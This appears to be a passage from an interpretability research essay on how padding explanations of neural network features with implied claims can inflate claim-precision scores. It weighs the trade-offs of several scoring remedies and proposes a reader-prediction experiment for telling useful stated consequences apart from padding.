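There seems to be no published test of whether implied claims raise the scores of explanations of neural networks. The nearest evidence is an experiment on length in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), in which two models wrote labels of at most ten words. Simulation scores fell for features in Apertus 8B but hardly changed for those in Pythia 160M. The limit had little effect on fuzzing scores. Where scores fell, the limit may have removed useful content, so the experiment doesn't show how much padding contributes to scores.

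The case for networks therefore rests on argument. The derivation applies whenever a judge scores claims separately and averages the scores, whether the claims are about a film director or an activation. Real descriptions of activations also contain both safe and risky claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 64% of one natural language autoencoder's claims about themes and 24% of its specific details. At those rates, replacing two themes and eight details with eight themes and two details would raise the expected score from 32% to 56% without making either kind of claim more accurate.

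We don't know how often models pad their explanations in practice. The pressure to pad should be strongest when developers select or train explanations on claim precision. Reconstruction and detection scores don't average over claims, so adding implied claims doesn't automatically raise them. Padding might still affect detection, because a scorer that reads "King Jungjong, Korean history, history, past events" could treat the label as broad and accept any text about history. Researchers could test this easily by adding implied claims to existing labels and scoring them again.

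### What each remedy breaks

The most direct remedy is to remove every claim that another claim implies. This works on the King Jungjong label, but it also removes credit for partly correct answers. A researcher who names the wrong Korean king would score the same as one who says that the unit fires on recipes. The remedy would also leave in obvious claims that no other claim implies, which is why CORE needs its weights and its list of trivial statements.

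Scoring the conjunction means asking whether everything in the explanation is true. Adding implied claims then doesn't change the score, because the joint probability stays the same. But a single false detail makes the whole explanation false, a problem Min and colleagues introduced partial credit to solve. An explanation with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has only a 36% chance of being completely right, so the safest strategy would be to make one vague claim.

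Another approach is to credit each claim only for what it adds to the others, but the result depends on the order in which the scorer considers the claims. The table shows three ways to divide the 12 bits of the King Jungjong label.

| Claim | Most specific first | Most general first | Added to all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Jungjong (false) | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Korean history (true) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
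| History (true) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Past events (true) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the 12 bits earned by true claims | 0% | 33% | 0% |

Scoring the most general claim first gives sensible partial credit, since the label is right about Korean history and wrong about the king. Scoring each claim by what it adds to all the others avoids choosing an order, but it leaves 4 bits that aren't credited to any claim. It also gives no credit to a true claim that appears twice, because neither copy adds anything to the other.

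Even the general-first order can reward padding. If the label is only "King Jungjong", its one claim is false and it scores zero, while the padded version gets a third of the bits. To prevent this, the scorer would have to work out the same implied claims for every label, including those that don't state them. But "King Jungjong" also implies that the texts are about a monarch, a man and someone who has died, so someone must decide which implied claims count.

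Penalising length requires choosing the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, padding the explanation with three claims raised its expected score from 0.30 to 0.66, so a penalty of 0.13 per claim would remove the gain. But that penalty would also take 1.3 points from an explanation with ten separate, true claims, leaving it with a score below zero. Two-part scoring has a better-justified penalty because it measures length and fit in the same unit, but it must add no extra penalty for implied claims.

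*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) charges only for text beyond a minimal sufficient answer:

Excess length = max(0, length of the answer − length of the minimal answer)

This avoids penalising necessary content. It works for questions with a known short answer, but for most parts of a neural network, nobody knows what a sufficient explanation would say or how long it would be.

A cap on the number of claims is simpler and limits how far padding can raise a score. But a cap of four would still allow the whole King Jungjong example, and a complicated mechanism may need more than four claims. Some factual-precision metrics instead penalize short answers to stop models from scoring well by saying very little, which gives models another reason to pad.

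### When spelling out a consequence helps

The best argument for stating implied claims is that readers don't notice everything that follows from what they read. Suppose an explanation of the town hall network says that every letter starts with 1 point, that a slash between two digits adds 3, and that letters with more than 3 points go to the tax office. It follows that a library notice about loan 88/204 will go to the tax office. Stating this adds nothing to the explanation's content, but a clerk might not think of it, and it could be the most useful sentence in the text.

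An experiment can distinguish this kind of help from padding. One group of readers would get the original explanation, a second would get it with its consequences spelled out, and a third would get it with the same amount of added text, made up of repetition or obvious detail. All three groups would predict what the network does with inputs that the text doesn't mention. For example, after reading about the library notice, they might predict what the network does with a dental appointment card dated 12/06.

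If the consequences help, the second group should predict better than the other two. If readers or judges rate the longer explanations higher but predictions don't improve, the additions are padding for those readers. Some trials should start from a false explanation, to check whether true consequences make people more confident in it.

Spelling out an explanation's consequences helps some readers more than others. A strong language model may work them out unaided and gain nothing, while a person new to the subject gains a lot. The benefit should therefore be measured by a simulatability score for a particular kind of reader. Claim precision should be the same whether or not the explanation spells out its consequences.
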